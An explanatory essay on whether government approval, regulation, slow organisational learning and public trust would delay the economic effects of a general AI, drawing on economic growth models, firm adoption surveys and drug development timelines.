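# Would slow institutions delay the effects of a general AI? Government approval, regulation and public trust

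## What is the claim, and what kind of delay does it predict?

A general AI is a system that can do most of the mental work people do, at least as well as they can. Some economists, computer scientists and forecasters doubt that it would change medicine, construction, transport and government within a few years, as many forecasts assume. They point out that new drugs, buildings and services would still need official approval, that organisations change slowly, and that people may hesitate to act on a machine's advice. Daily life might therefore change little for years, perhaps decades, after the system arrived. Opponents of this view, who may assume an equally capable AI, reply that the gains would be too large to refuse for long, and that one permissive country could force the rest to follow.

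Some of the disagreement arises only because forecasts refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates three moments: when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national power. Forecasts of general AI refer to the first moment, and forecasts of "transformative AI" refer to the last. Transformative AI means AI whose effects are on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which forecasters often translate into a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and households, happens between the first moment and the last. A researcher who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs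 until 2045 may therefore both be right.

### The argument as premises

Stripped down, the argument for delay runs as follows.

1. The benefits of AI come from its use, and its mere existence in a laboratory brings few of them.
2. Many of the most valuable uses cannot start until some authority permits them, or cannot spread until people trust them.
3. Permission and trust move at human speed, and a more capable AI does little to hurry them.
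4. A general AI would therefore transform the economy and daily life only some time after its arrival.

The fullest defence is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They treat the first premise as close to obvious, and few critics attack it directly. One important exception is that AI companies use their own systems to write and test code without needing anyone's permission. This could make general AI arrive sooner, but hospitals would not be allowed to use it any sooner.

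Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence for the second premise. They list about 50 applications in which software predicts what individuals will do and an organisation uses the prediction to make decisions about them, such as who will reoffend, who will make an insurance claim or which child is at risk. Most still run on simple regression models with a few hand-picked variables, a decades-old technique. They think the main reason is safety, since complex models fail in ways that testing does not catch. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own validation. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was in effect using the diagnosis it was meant to predict. The example shows that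 caution can be justified. It is weaker evidence that safety explains the whole lag, because tight budgets and inertia would also keep the old regressions in place, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for more empirical work on the causes.

The third premise carries most of the weight. Whether it holds depends on what is causing the wait.

### Learning delay and permission delay

Learning delay is the time people and organisations spend working out how to use a technology well. Permission delay is the time lost because a law, an agency or a professional rule must allow a use before it can begin.

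The standard example of learning delay is the electrification of factories. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor retell, electric power did not show up in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners were free to electrify, but many found that it saved them little. The gains came once they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Industries had to discover all this by experiment.

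It is uncertain how far the example applies to AI. Sarma and colleagues put the lag in American manufacturing at two to four decades, but they warn against assuming the same for AI, because software reaches users almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that making a tool available doesn't mean people use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

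Drug approval is an example of permission delay. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) supposes that AI multiplies the number of good pharmaceutical ideas by ten. He argues that the supply of new medicines would then depend on the rate of approval rather than the rate of discovery, until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changes how it works. "Approval" here covers both the clinical trials and the FDA review that follows them. Even a company that had fully learnt how to use AI would still have to wait for approval.

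Learning delay and permission delay respond to different pressures. A firm can shorten its own learning delay, and its rivals must then copy it or lose customers. It cannot shorten permission delay this way, because the rule binds all of them. Learning also brings benefits gradually, while permission usually brings them only once it is granted. A factory halfway through its redesign may already be saving money, but a drug halfway through approval treats nobody outside a trial. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor make nearly the same distinction. They write that users change their habits slowly but predictably, while legal and institutional reform needs collective action and is much harder to forecast. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious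 drawbacks of not modernising it.

Learning and waiting for permission sometimes overlap, as when an agency demands evidence that the applicant can get only through cautious use.

### The skilled immigrant

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, combined the two delays in a 2021 post. He gave three reasons to expect transformative AI later than most forecasters did. First, technologies usually take decades to matter after they are invented. Second, researchers overestimate how general their latest systems are, as they did in the 1950s and 1960s when they thought a machine that could play chess would soon do everything else. Third, regulation would slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. He found it hard to see transformative developments arriving within 50 years.

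In the discussion that followed, one participant disputed the first reason, arguing that an ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it, but a general AI needs neither. It can take existing jobs, much as a highly educated immigrant finds work within weeks of entering a labour market. If no employer wants it, it can found its own company, build factories, sell products and invest the profits in founding more companies.

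This is a strong answer to learning delay. Factory owners took decades to discover the production line because they had to work it out themselves, and a general AI could work it out for them. Some delay would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so even a brilliant newcomer has to learn it on the job. Cowen expects that in teams of humans and AIs, the humans would soon be the weakest members and limit the team's pace. But human recruits pick up unwritten knowledge in months or a few years, and a company founded by an AI would have no old habits to lose, so it is hard to see how these delays could last 40 years. The reply does assume an AI that needs no special arrangements, but less complete systems will come first, and firms will have to learn how to use them.

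The answer is much weaker against permission delay, as the comparison itself shows. An immigrant usually needs a work permit, and even a gifted foreign surgeon needs a local licence before operating. A company founded by an AI would need the same building permits as its human competitors and would have to submit the same trial results for a new drug. It might prepare the applications faster, but that helps only if preparing them is what takes the time.

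The AI would also start with a disadvantage that the immigrant does not have. Barnett argued later in the same discussion that people have a great deal of informal experience with how reliable other people are, but very little with AI systems, so they will want to see a long record before trusting AI with safety-critical work. He pointed to regulators' doubts about Tesla's driver-assistance system, which he estimated already did what people wanted in perhaps more than 99 per cent of situations. By then, two years after the post, he had shortened his forecast and no longer stood by some of what he had written about generality, but he still thought the argument from regulation was underrated.

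### Years, decades or never

People who accept some version of the argument disagree widely about the length of the delay. The weak claim is that institutions add years, and even Barnett's critics mostly granted this. One objected that his reasons would apply equally to smartphones or reusable rockets and didn't support a figure like 50 years. The critic suggested adding about five years to any existing forecast, and another participant had adjusted their forecast by about that much. A five-year delay would matter a lot to a patient or an investor, but the transformation could still be very fast by historical standards.

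The middle claim is that the delay lasts decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor are its main defenders. They say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods can be sped up without limit, because the slow steps are building applications for particular sectors and then getting organisations to change around them. The performance of a new model, whether startling or disappointing, is therefore not evidence for or against the claim. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, describe a world in which people and organisations remain in control of AI, and decline to predict what comes after that world. Their account largely leaves out an AI that founds its own companies. It therefore works better as an account of powerful tools than as a refutation of the skilled immigrant argument, and for a general AI in the full sense it has to depend more on the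 need for permission.

Cowen's view is harder to classify. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and calls this "very much a guess". His reasons are regulation, slow adopters, workers who hate AI, energy shortages, and the steadiness of growth at around 2 per cent through all past inventions. He stresses that none of these rests on pessimism about the models. He adds that with compounding the world becomes very different after a few decades, but the difference in measured output is smaller than that suggests. An economy that grows by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 2 ends up about 16 per cent larger after thirty years, which is a worthwhile gain but far smaller than an industrial revolution. If AI never added more than half a point a year, its effect would be permanently modest and not simply late.

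That brings it close to the strong claim that the transformation never appears in the growth figures. Eli Dourado reached the strong claim in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023) by going through the American economy sector by sector. In housing, the main cost is land-use policy, which is decided by local politics. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a power line or a mine faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. It took a pandemic for health care to adopt even modest telemedicine. The one industry he felt sure AI would disrupt was the media, where publishing doesn't require an environmental impact statement, and he put that at perhaps 2 per cent of world output. He concluded that, however good the models become, the machine learning age will be visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics unless people do the political work of reform.

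Dourado's claim is conditional, and he does not predict that the reforms will fail. He recalls that as a teenager he watched a one-frame-per-second clip and wrongly decided that online video would never work. His survey also does not settle the arithmetic question of whether a few blocked sectors can hold down the growth of a whole economy.

His measure, total factor productivity, also has limits. RAND describes it as the growth in output per hour that remains after accounting for better-qualified labour and additional capital. Statisticians struggle to value free software or improvements in a laptop whose price has not changed, and the measure barely captures longer healthy lives. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that better health and clean energy will matter more for human well-being than anything AI does for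 growth. The strong claim could then be right about measured productivity but wrong about people's lives. However, new treatments and power plants need permission, so slow institutions could delay these benefits too.

### Where firms stood in late 2026

The best ongoing measure of how widely US businesses use AI is a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and between 7 and 13 per cent said yes, depending on their size. In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, so the earlier and later figures do not form a single series. On the broader question, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of all businesses using AI rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to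 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the last six surveys and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of the firms were using AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's own small-business programme, who are not typical owners. The surveys differ so much in who answers and what counts as use that no single figure should be treated as the adoption rate.

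The surveys agree more closely on how deeply firms use AI. Only 15 per cent of the Goldman Sachs alumni had fully integrated it into their core operations. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Spread evenly, the productivity gain is just under half a percentage point a year, about the size of Cowen's guess, and the output gain is roughly half that.

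This looks more like learning delay than permission delay, because an office needs no licence to draft its letters with a chatbot. It fits the electrification story well, although three years is far too short to distinguish a five-year lag from a forty-year one, and none of these firms was employing the skilled immigrant of the 2021 discussion. The health care figures also suggest that permission is not the main source of delay. According to Kent Applied, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI in the Census data rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent over the same eleven months. That puts one of the most heavily regulated parts of the economy ahead of the average. But the survey counts AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI to write appointment reminders counts as much as one that uses it to read scans, and only the second is likely to need a regulator's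 approval.

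## Can a few slow sectors hold back the whole economy?

A clinic that drafts its letters in seconds treats no more patients if every patient still waits for a doctor to read a scan. The more an economy's tasks depend on one another, the more easily it can get stuck in the same way. *The Great Inflection*, a debate by Matt Clancy and Besiroglu published in June 2023, uses the usual illustration of an assembly line. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, supposes that inventing a new technology takes many tasks, none of which can be skipped. Machines take over half of the tasks and finish them almost instantly, but the other half take as long as before, so inventions arrive no faster.

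The result improves if the displaced workers can retrain and join the remaining stations. Each station then has twice the staff and finishes in half the time, so the pace of invention only doubles, even though machines do half of the work extremely fast.

Economists call a version of this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the weakest sector can constrain the growth of the rest. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* imagines an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where AI makes the writers a hundred times faster but doesn't help the builders. Because people can't easily substitute think-pieces for buildings, construction takes up a growing share of spending, and the economy may only double in size. The essay adds that housing, energy, transport and health care, the kind of blocked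 sectors Dourado surveyed, make up over a third of US output.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express the assembly line comparison as a formula. In it, f is the share of tasks that AI cannot take over cheaply, either because it lacks the ability or because a law reserves them for people. ρ (rho) measures how well plenty of one task's output makes up for a shortage of another's. At ρ = 1, the outputs of different tasks are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, every task is essential, and the economy gets closer to a strict assembly line as ρ becomes more negative.

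Economists usually express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two things buyers use when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so the elasticity is one half when ρ = −1 and one third when ρ = −2.

The model starts with a fixed stock of resources, such as workers and equipment, spread evenly over all tasks. AI then makes the automated tasks almost free, so that the economy can have practically unlimited amounts of them, and all the original resources move to the tasks that remain. Output rises by a factor of

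f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose a tenth of tasks stay unautomated and ρ is −1. The exponent is then −2, and output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from concentrating all the workers on the unautomated tasks, which gives each of those tasks ten times the resources. The other factor of ten comes from the abundant output of the automated tasks, which partly makes up for what is scarce.

Suppose that a quarter of tasks stay unautomated and ρ is −2. The exponent is then −1.5, and output rises only 8-fold. Moving the workers contributes a factor of four, and the cheap output contributes a factor of two. Erdil and Besiroglu use these less favourable values for a world in which AI is too unreliable to work without human supervision. They concede that growth might well not be explosive in such a world, though they think both values are pessimistic.

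Moving workers to the remaining tasks may not help much where the obstacle is getting permission. A displaced copywriter cannot become a surgeon without a licence, and adding workers doesn't shorten a compulsory waiting period. If nobody could move to the remaining tasks, the same model would give a 10-fold gain instead of a 100-fold gain, and a 2-fold gain instead of an 8-fold gain.

Nobody knows the right values with any confidence. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have no good information about f, and they take their range for the elasticity, 0.45 to 0.87, from other economists' estimates for capital and labour in the United States. With f at a tenth, the gain is about 66-fold at the bottom of that range and an absurd 50 million-fold or so at the top. The top figure is so high because the calculation treats automated tasks as almost free, an assumption that Erdil and Besiroglu warn inflates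 the results when ρ is close to zero. If AI could add at most nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation could not raise output more than tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

Some later evidence points to the bottom of the range. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which would put the gain at roughly 50- to 100-fold. But the paper also explains that this elasticity differs from the elasticity between tasks once firms can respond to prices by automating more, so all these estimates are proxies for the number the formula needs.

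### What delay does to the growth rate

Institutions could affect whether even a hundredfold gain is explosive, because the growth rate depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in a year is more than 30 per cent above its previous peak. The table shows the average annual growth from AI alone when each of the two gains is spread over different periods.

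| Years to complete the gain | 100-fold gain | 8-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 23% |
| 20 | 26% | 11% |
| 40 | 12% | 5% |
| 80 | 6% | 3% |

The 100-fold gain averages more than 30 per cent growth a year only if it happens within about 17.5 years, and the 8-fold gain only if it happens within about eight. Delay alone can therefore turn explosive growth into fast but ordinary growth, even if AI eventually takes over all the same tasks. Spread over 80 years, the 100-fold gain would average about 6 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but China grew faster for long stretches while it was catching up.

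Slow approvals flatten growth only if some uses of AI get through earlier than others. If a government held back every use for ten years and then released them all on the same day, the growth explosion would come ten years late and be just as sharp. Staggered approval seems more likely, because drug regulators, planning boards and licensing bodies work separately and at different speeds.

An average growth rate also doesn't show when the growth happens. Suppose that automation rises steadily from zero to 90 per cent of tasks over 40 years, with ρ at −1. Growth averages 12 per cent a year, but it starts at about 5 per cent and exceeds 30 per cent in each of the last three years, because the remaining tasks are by then severe bottlenecks and automating them raises output sharply. If the same process takes 80 years, growth never reaches 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think that technical obstacles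 could stretch the transition to 30 or 40 years at most, and that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

The gains could arrive even later and more suddenly than the formula implies. In a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell describes a worker who has to write an email explaining an idea and then discuss it on a video call. An AI could write the email, but the worker would then have to study it before the call, which takes longer than writing it herself. Automating the email saves no time until AI can also handle the call. Something similar may happen where a professional has to sign off an AI's work, since a doctor who must answer for a report may need to review the whole case anyway.

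### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and co-author of the formula, were debating AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20 per cent a year per person, sustained for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65 per cent once such AI exists, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent, with most of that probability on growth at the low end of the explosive range.

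Clancy relied mainly on history. He supposed that people automate 1 per cent of the tasks involved in invention each year and move to the tasks that remain, while each task needs 1 per cent more hours a year because new ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 per cent. That resembles the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators without visibly speeding up growth. In this account, growth can explode only if automation speeds up greatly or becomes complete.

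Besiroglu replied that a few bottlenecks would not be enough to keep growth ordinary. With three quarters of tasks automated, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs, but digital workers run on chips, and companies can make more chips. He thought output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if people still did a quarter of tasks. The formula gives an increase that large if ρ is no lower than about −1 (16-fold at −1), but not if ρ is −2. He said that to argue growth will stay ordinary, Clancy would have to show either that substitution is much harder than the evidence suggests or that automation will take about a century.

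Besiroglu also expected investment to flow to whatever is scarce. If AI struggles with physical work, manufactured goods will stay expensive while knowledge work becomes cheap, and investors will put money and AI into automating factories. Clancy answered that this has always been true. Over the past century, wages and research spending rose and the rewards for automating the remaining jobs grew, yet economic growth did not speed up. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas a system that can do everything a person can do could take over many tasks at once.

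That is a good reason to doubt that history settles the matter, but Besiroglu's point about investment is weaker when the obstacle is getting permission rather than developing technology. An investor can pay engineers to build a better robot but cannot simply buy a change in the law. A high price for a scarce service gives investors a reason to lobby for reform, but it also gives the people who profit from the scarcity a reason to lobby against it.

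Clancy's best guess was that "a billion little bottlenecks" would keep slowing the rate at which AI takes over tasks. Some are physical. Robots may lag behind software, raw materials may run short, and crops and experiments take time. People may also want human performers and teachers, or insist on human judges and politicians. Other bottlenecks are legal. Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, new drugs need clinical trials, autonomous aircraft need clearance, and plumbers, cosmetologists and lawyers need licences. He expected governments to update these rules eventually, through slow and messy democratic politics. He thought no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but that together they might.

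He accepted that AI would meet little resistance in some sectors and that progress there might be explosive. But unless demand for those sectors' products grew just as dramatically, their prices would fall and they would make up only a small share of total output. The formula gives the same result. With ρ at −1, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by less than a quarter, while going from 80 to 90 per cent quadruples it. Unregulated office work could therefore improve enormously and add only modestly to measured growth.

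Besiroglu conceded that regulation would keep AI out of some services, such as law and medicine, and that it had arguably held back nuclear energy. But he doubted that the nuclear precedent applied to AI, because a technology that could multiply output many times would create far stronger incentives to remove or evade the rules. He thought AI might also weaken workers' political power, giving the people who profit from AI more influence over regulation. Clancy pointed out that Besiroglu was assuming AI is already very powerful. If other bottlenecks keep its benefits modest, there will be only modest pressure to reform the rules.

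The objection is good, but it applies only to an AI less capable than the one Besiroglu and Clancy had agreed to discuss. A general AI could show people what they were missing before regulators allowed them to have it. By the end of the discussion, Besiroglu had widened his estimate to between 25 and 75 per cent, and Clancy still doubted that economic models could forecast so far outside historical experience.

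### Models and forecasts from 2026

Jones and Tonetti have since built a model much like Clancy's and fitted it to American data. They call essential tasks weak links because one that lags limits total production, even if every other task's output is infinite. Growth accelerates in the model because automation produces ideas, and ideas produce more automation. But if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. Charles Jones also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth speeds up, which delays the large gains.

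The paper is a preliminary version, and its authors warn that the numbers may change. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call heroic. Shortly before the date on that version, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted figures from the paper that sound gloomier: output 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

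Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fastest scenario, with growth of 13 per cent by 2040, is too slow. It predicts at least 30 per cent by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers possible. Much of this dispute is about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the delay comes from tasks that only people can do, because human workers improve slowly. A task that AI could do but the law reserves for people would hold output back in the same way. A breakthrough in capability would let AI do the first kind of task, but the legal restrictions on the second would remain.

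Forecasters mostly expect modest effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how AI would change the US economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers led the work, the respondents included 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Official and private forecasters typically predict 2 per cent over the medium run. That half-point difference matches Cowen's guess. But a forecast of total growth reflects regulation along with every other obstacle, so it cannot show how much the need for permission slows growth.

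### What regulation has cost so far

In the best-known attempt to isolate the effect of regulation on growth, Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto estimated in 2020 that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 had slowed US growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, mainly by distorting investment. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) repeats the estimate, which implies that the economy would have been nearly 25 per cent, or about $4 trillion, larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. McLaughlin also co-wrote that report, so it is not independent confirmation.

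The estimate uses RegData, a database that McLaughlin helped create. Its software searches regulations for words that usually signal an obligation or a ban, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", and counts each one as a restriction. It then matches the rules to the industries they are likely to affect. Coffey and his co-authors used the counts in a growth model to calculate how the economy would have grown without the additional rules.

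In *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), the law professor Jodi Short lists nine faults in this kind of counting. A rule that mine operators must put the right telephone number on a form counts as much as one requiring elaborate safety measures underground. A rule for a handful of people counts as much as one for millions of workplaces, and a rule that no agency enforces counts in full. The software also counts the "must" in "Must I do X?" when the answer is no. Many restrictions bind the government itself, and others set conditions for a grant or lease that nobody has to apply for. The count also leaves out the benefits of regulation to companies, such as cheaper capital where securities rules are strong.

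The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings 'Trickle Down' Illogic to Regulatory 'Costs' Estimates* criticises both the study's growth model and its data. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation, while the Mercatus Center, the research centre that produced the study, generally favours less. McLaughlin (2026) acknowledges that no metric is perfect and that "not every 'must' carries the same cost", but defends the counts as consistent and comparable over time.

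His defence works fairly well against the telephone-number objection. If trivial rules make up a steady share of the total, the count can still show whether the burden is growing. But his defence does not account for the benefits of the rules. An economy that kept the rules of 1980 might have produced more, but it might also have had more accidents and dirtier air, and output figures do not subtract most of that harm. It is also unclear whether the rules slowed growth, since governments may write more rules for industries that are already in trouble.

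British Columbia offers something closer to an experiment, because a newly elected government began cutting the province's rules in 2001. *Regulation and Economic Growth*, by Coffey and McLaughlin, finds that cutting regulations by about 36 per cent was associated with roughly one percentage point more growth a year. That is consistent with the federal estimate, but it covers only one province, and two of the same researchers produced it, again using RegData.

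Even if the 0.8-point figure were exactly right, it would be a poor guide to how much regulation would slow a general AI. The count does not separate rules that make a company wait for approval from rules about how it must behave once it has started. The figure also comes from decades when no technology offered anything close to a hundredfold gain. More is lost by forbidding a technology when it is more valuable, so the loss from the same rules could be far more than 0.8 points a year if they blocked important uses of AI.

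Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that rules would reduce growth most if they kept machines from taking on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving at their historical rates but had done only the tasks they did in 1950, American private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. A rule that lets hospitals buy better scanners every year but allows only doctors to read the scans has a similar effect, and may give up much of what AI could add.

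## How much of the wait for a new medicine could AI remove?

In Cowen's example, AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, but the result depends on the steps that follow. A possible medicine must pass laboratory and animal tests, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review, and then somebody has to agree to pay for it. AI could speed up some of these steps far more than others.

### From idea to patient

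The search usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and adjust it until they have a candidate worth testing in people. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the traditional time from target to candidate at three to four years. Researchers then test the candidate in animals for poisonous effects. Much of this work has to wait for biological processes. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, notes that human cells divide only about once a day, and that copying DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Greater intelligence cannot make the cells divide faster, though robots could run more experiments at the same time.

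Before starting human trials, an American company must send its plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to object, and get an ethics board's approval. Phase I tests safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II enrolls up to several hundred patients to look for signs that the drug works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The table combines a rough figure for the early work with averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

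| Step | Typical time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 4 to 5 years | Laboratory work, growing cells, watching animals |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | Raising the dose in steps, watching for side effects, planning the next trial |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | Finding patients, waiting to see whether they improve |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | Finding many more patients, waiting for outcomes |
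| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | The agency's own clock, plus any corrections |
| Decision to pay | Weeks to more than a year | Negotiating a price, judging value for money |

The last step varies most between countries. American insurers each decide what to cover, while in much of Europe a public body must first agree on a price.

The clinical steps add up to ten and a half years. By a rough estimate, review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes up the least of that time. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, to 9.9 months in the decade after 2012.

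Finding patients takes much longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at the research company IQVIA, reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. If each of the three trials took that long to fill, recruitment would take about four years.

There are also long gaps in which no trial is running. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed*, published in Applied Clinical Trials, reports Tufts University research that found an average gap of 21.6 months between Phases II and III in 2014 to 2018, nearly double the earlier figure. Companies blamed drawn-out exchanges with regulators, but also their own late decisions and failure to plan for tasks such as manufacturing trial supplies.

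Subtracting recruitment, this one gap and the review leaves a little under four years for treating patients and observing the results. This estimate is crude because it mixes figures from different years, Phase I trials often fill quickly, and doctors begin treating patients before recruitment ends. But it suggests that organising trials takes at least as long as treating and observing patients, and that each takes far longer than the FDA's formal review.

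The FDA still matters because its rules largely determine how many patients a company must recruit and how long it must follow them. Some of the trial time is therefore permission delay, but not all of it, since doctors and insurers would want evidence that a drug works even if no law required it.

### What faster discovery would save

Suppose discovery takes four years, trials take seven and review takes one, for a total of twelve years. If AI cut discovery to six months and review to five weeks, discovery would be eight times faster and review about ten times faster, but the drug would still take about 7.6 years because the trials would still take seven.

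To save more, AI would have to shorten the trials. Suppose that three of the seven years are spent on recruitment, one and a half on gaps, and two and a half on treatment and follow-up. If AI halved the recruitment time and eliminated the gaps, the trials would take four years and the whole process about 4.6. AI can already match patients to trials, choose clinics and draft documents, so it could plausibly save some of this time. Treatment and follow-up would be much harder to shorten, because patients have to take the drug and the disease has to respond.

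Clinical development has so far got slower, taking 10 years in 2025 compared with 8.9 in 2024, according to the IQVIA executive. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. These figures are a poor test of AI because most of the drugs that finished development in 2025 had entered trials long before today's systems existed.

### More medicines or quicker medicines

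AI could also increase the number of drugs that succeed. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a news report from October 2026, says that regulators approve about 12 per cent of drug candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades. If AI doubled that rate, 100 candidates would yield 24 medicines instead of 12. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports that the FDA approved 46 new drugs that year, so the annual number might eventually exceed 90. Trials would not be shorter, and if the improvement came from better molecules entering Phase I, most of the extra medicines would be about a decade away.

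Better molecules raise the success rate by producing more medicines from the same number of candidates. Abandoning likely failures before they enter trials also raises the rate, but it adds no medicines unless companies spend the savings on other candidates.

That money could be considerable. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the average cost of developing one drug at $172.7 million. Including failures raises it to $515.8 million, and including the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited raises it to $879.3 million. Failure and waiting each account for about two fifths of that total. Estimates vary widely. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* estimates a mean of $1.31 billion for drugs approved in 2019, but a median of $708 million,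 because a few very expensive drugs pull up the average.

There is some evidence that AI already improves success rates in Phase I. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Nearly 90 per cent of those that completed Phase I succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 per cent historically. In Phase II, the rate was about 40 per cent, which is typical. If success rates in the later phases stayed the same, the Phase I improvement would multiply a candidate's overall chance of success by 1.4 to 2.25.

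*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the pattern by what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on whether scientists have understood the disease. Critics instead attribute the Phase I result to the choice of targets, because most of these programmes worked on well-studied ones with familiar chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway.

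Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, tries to make the comparison fairer by looking only at small companies. Their AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I 75 per cent of the time, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, and did about as well as those drugs in Phase II. This suggests that the higher Phase I pass rate didn't simply come from bad drugs that would fail later. But the group was small, too few of the drugs had reached Phase III to judge how well they did there, and there was no gain in overall speed.

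Other companies hope to predict which drugs will fail. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulated six prominent drug trials and gave its forecasts to Reuters before the results came out. Five were right. The company correctly predicted that a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis would disappoint, for instance, but wrongly predicted that Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen would succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11 per cent of the time, so the record is promising but far too short to justify skipping a trial.

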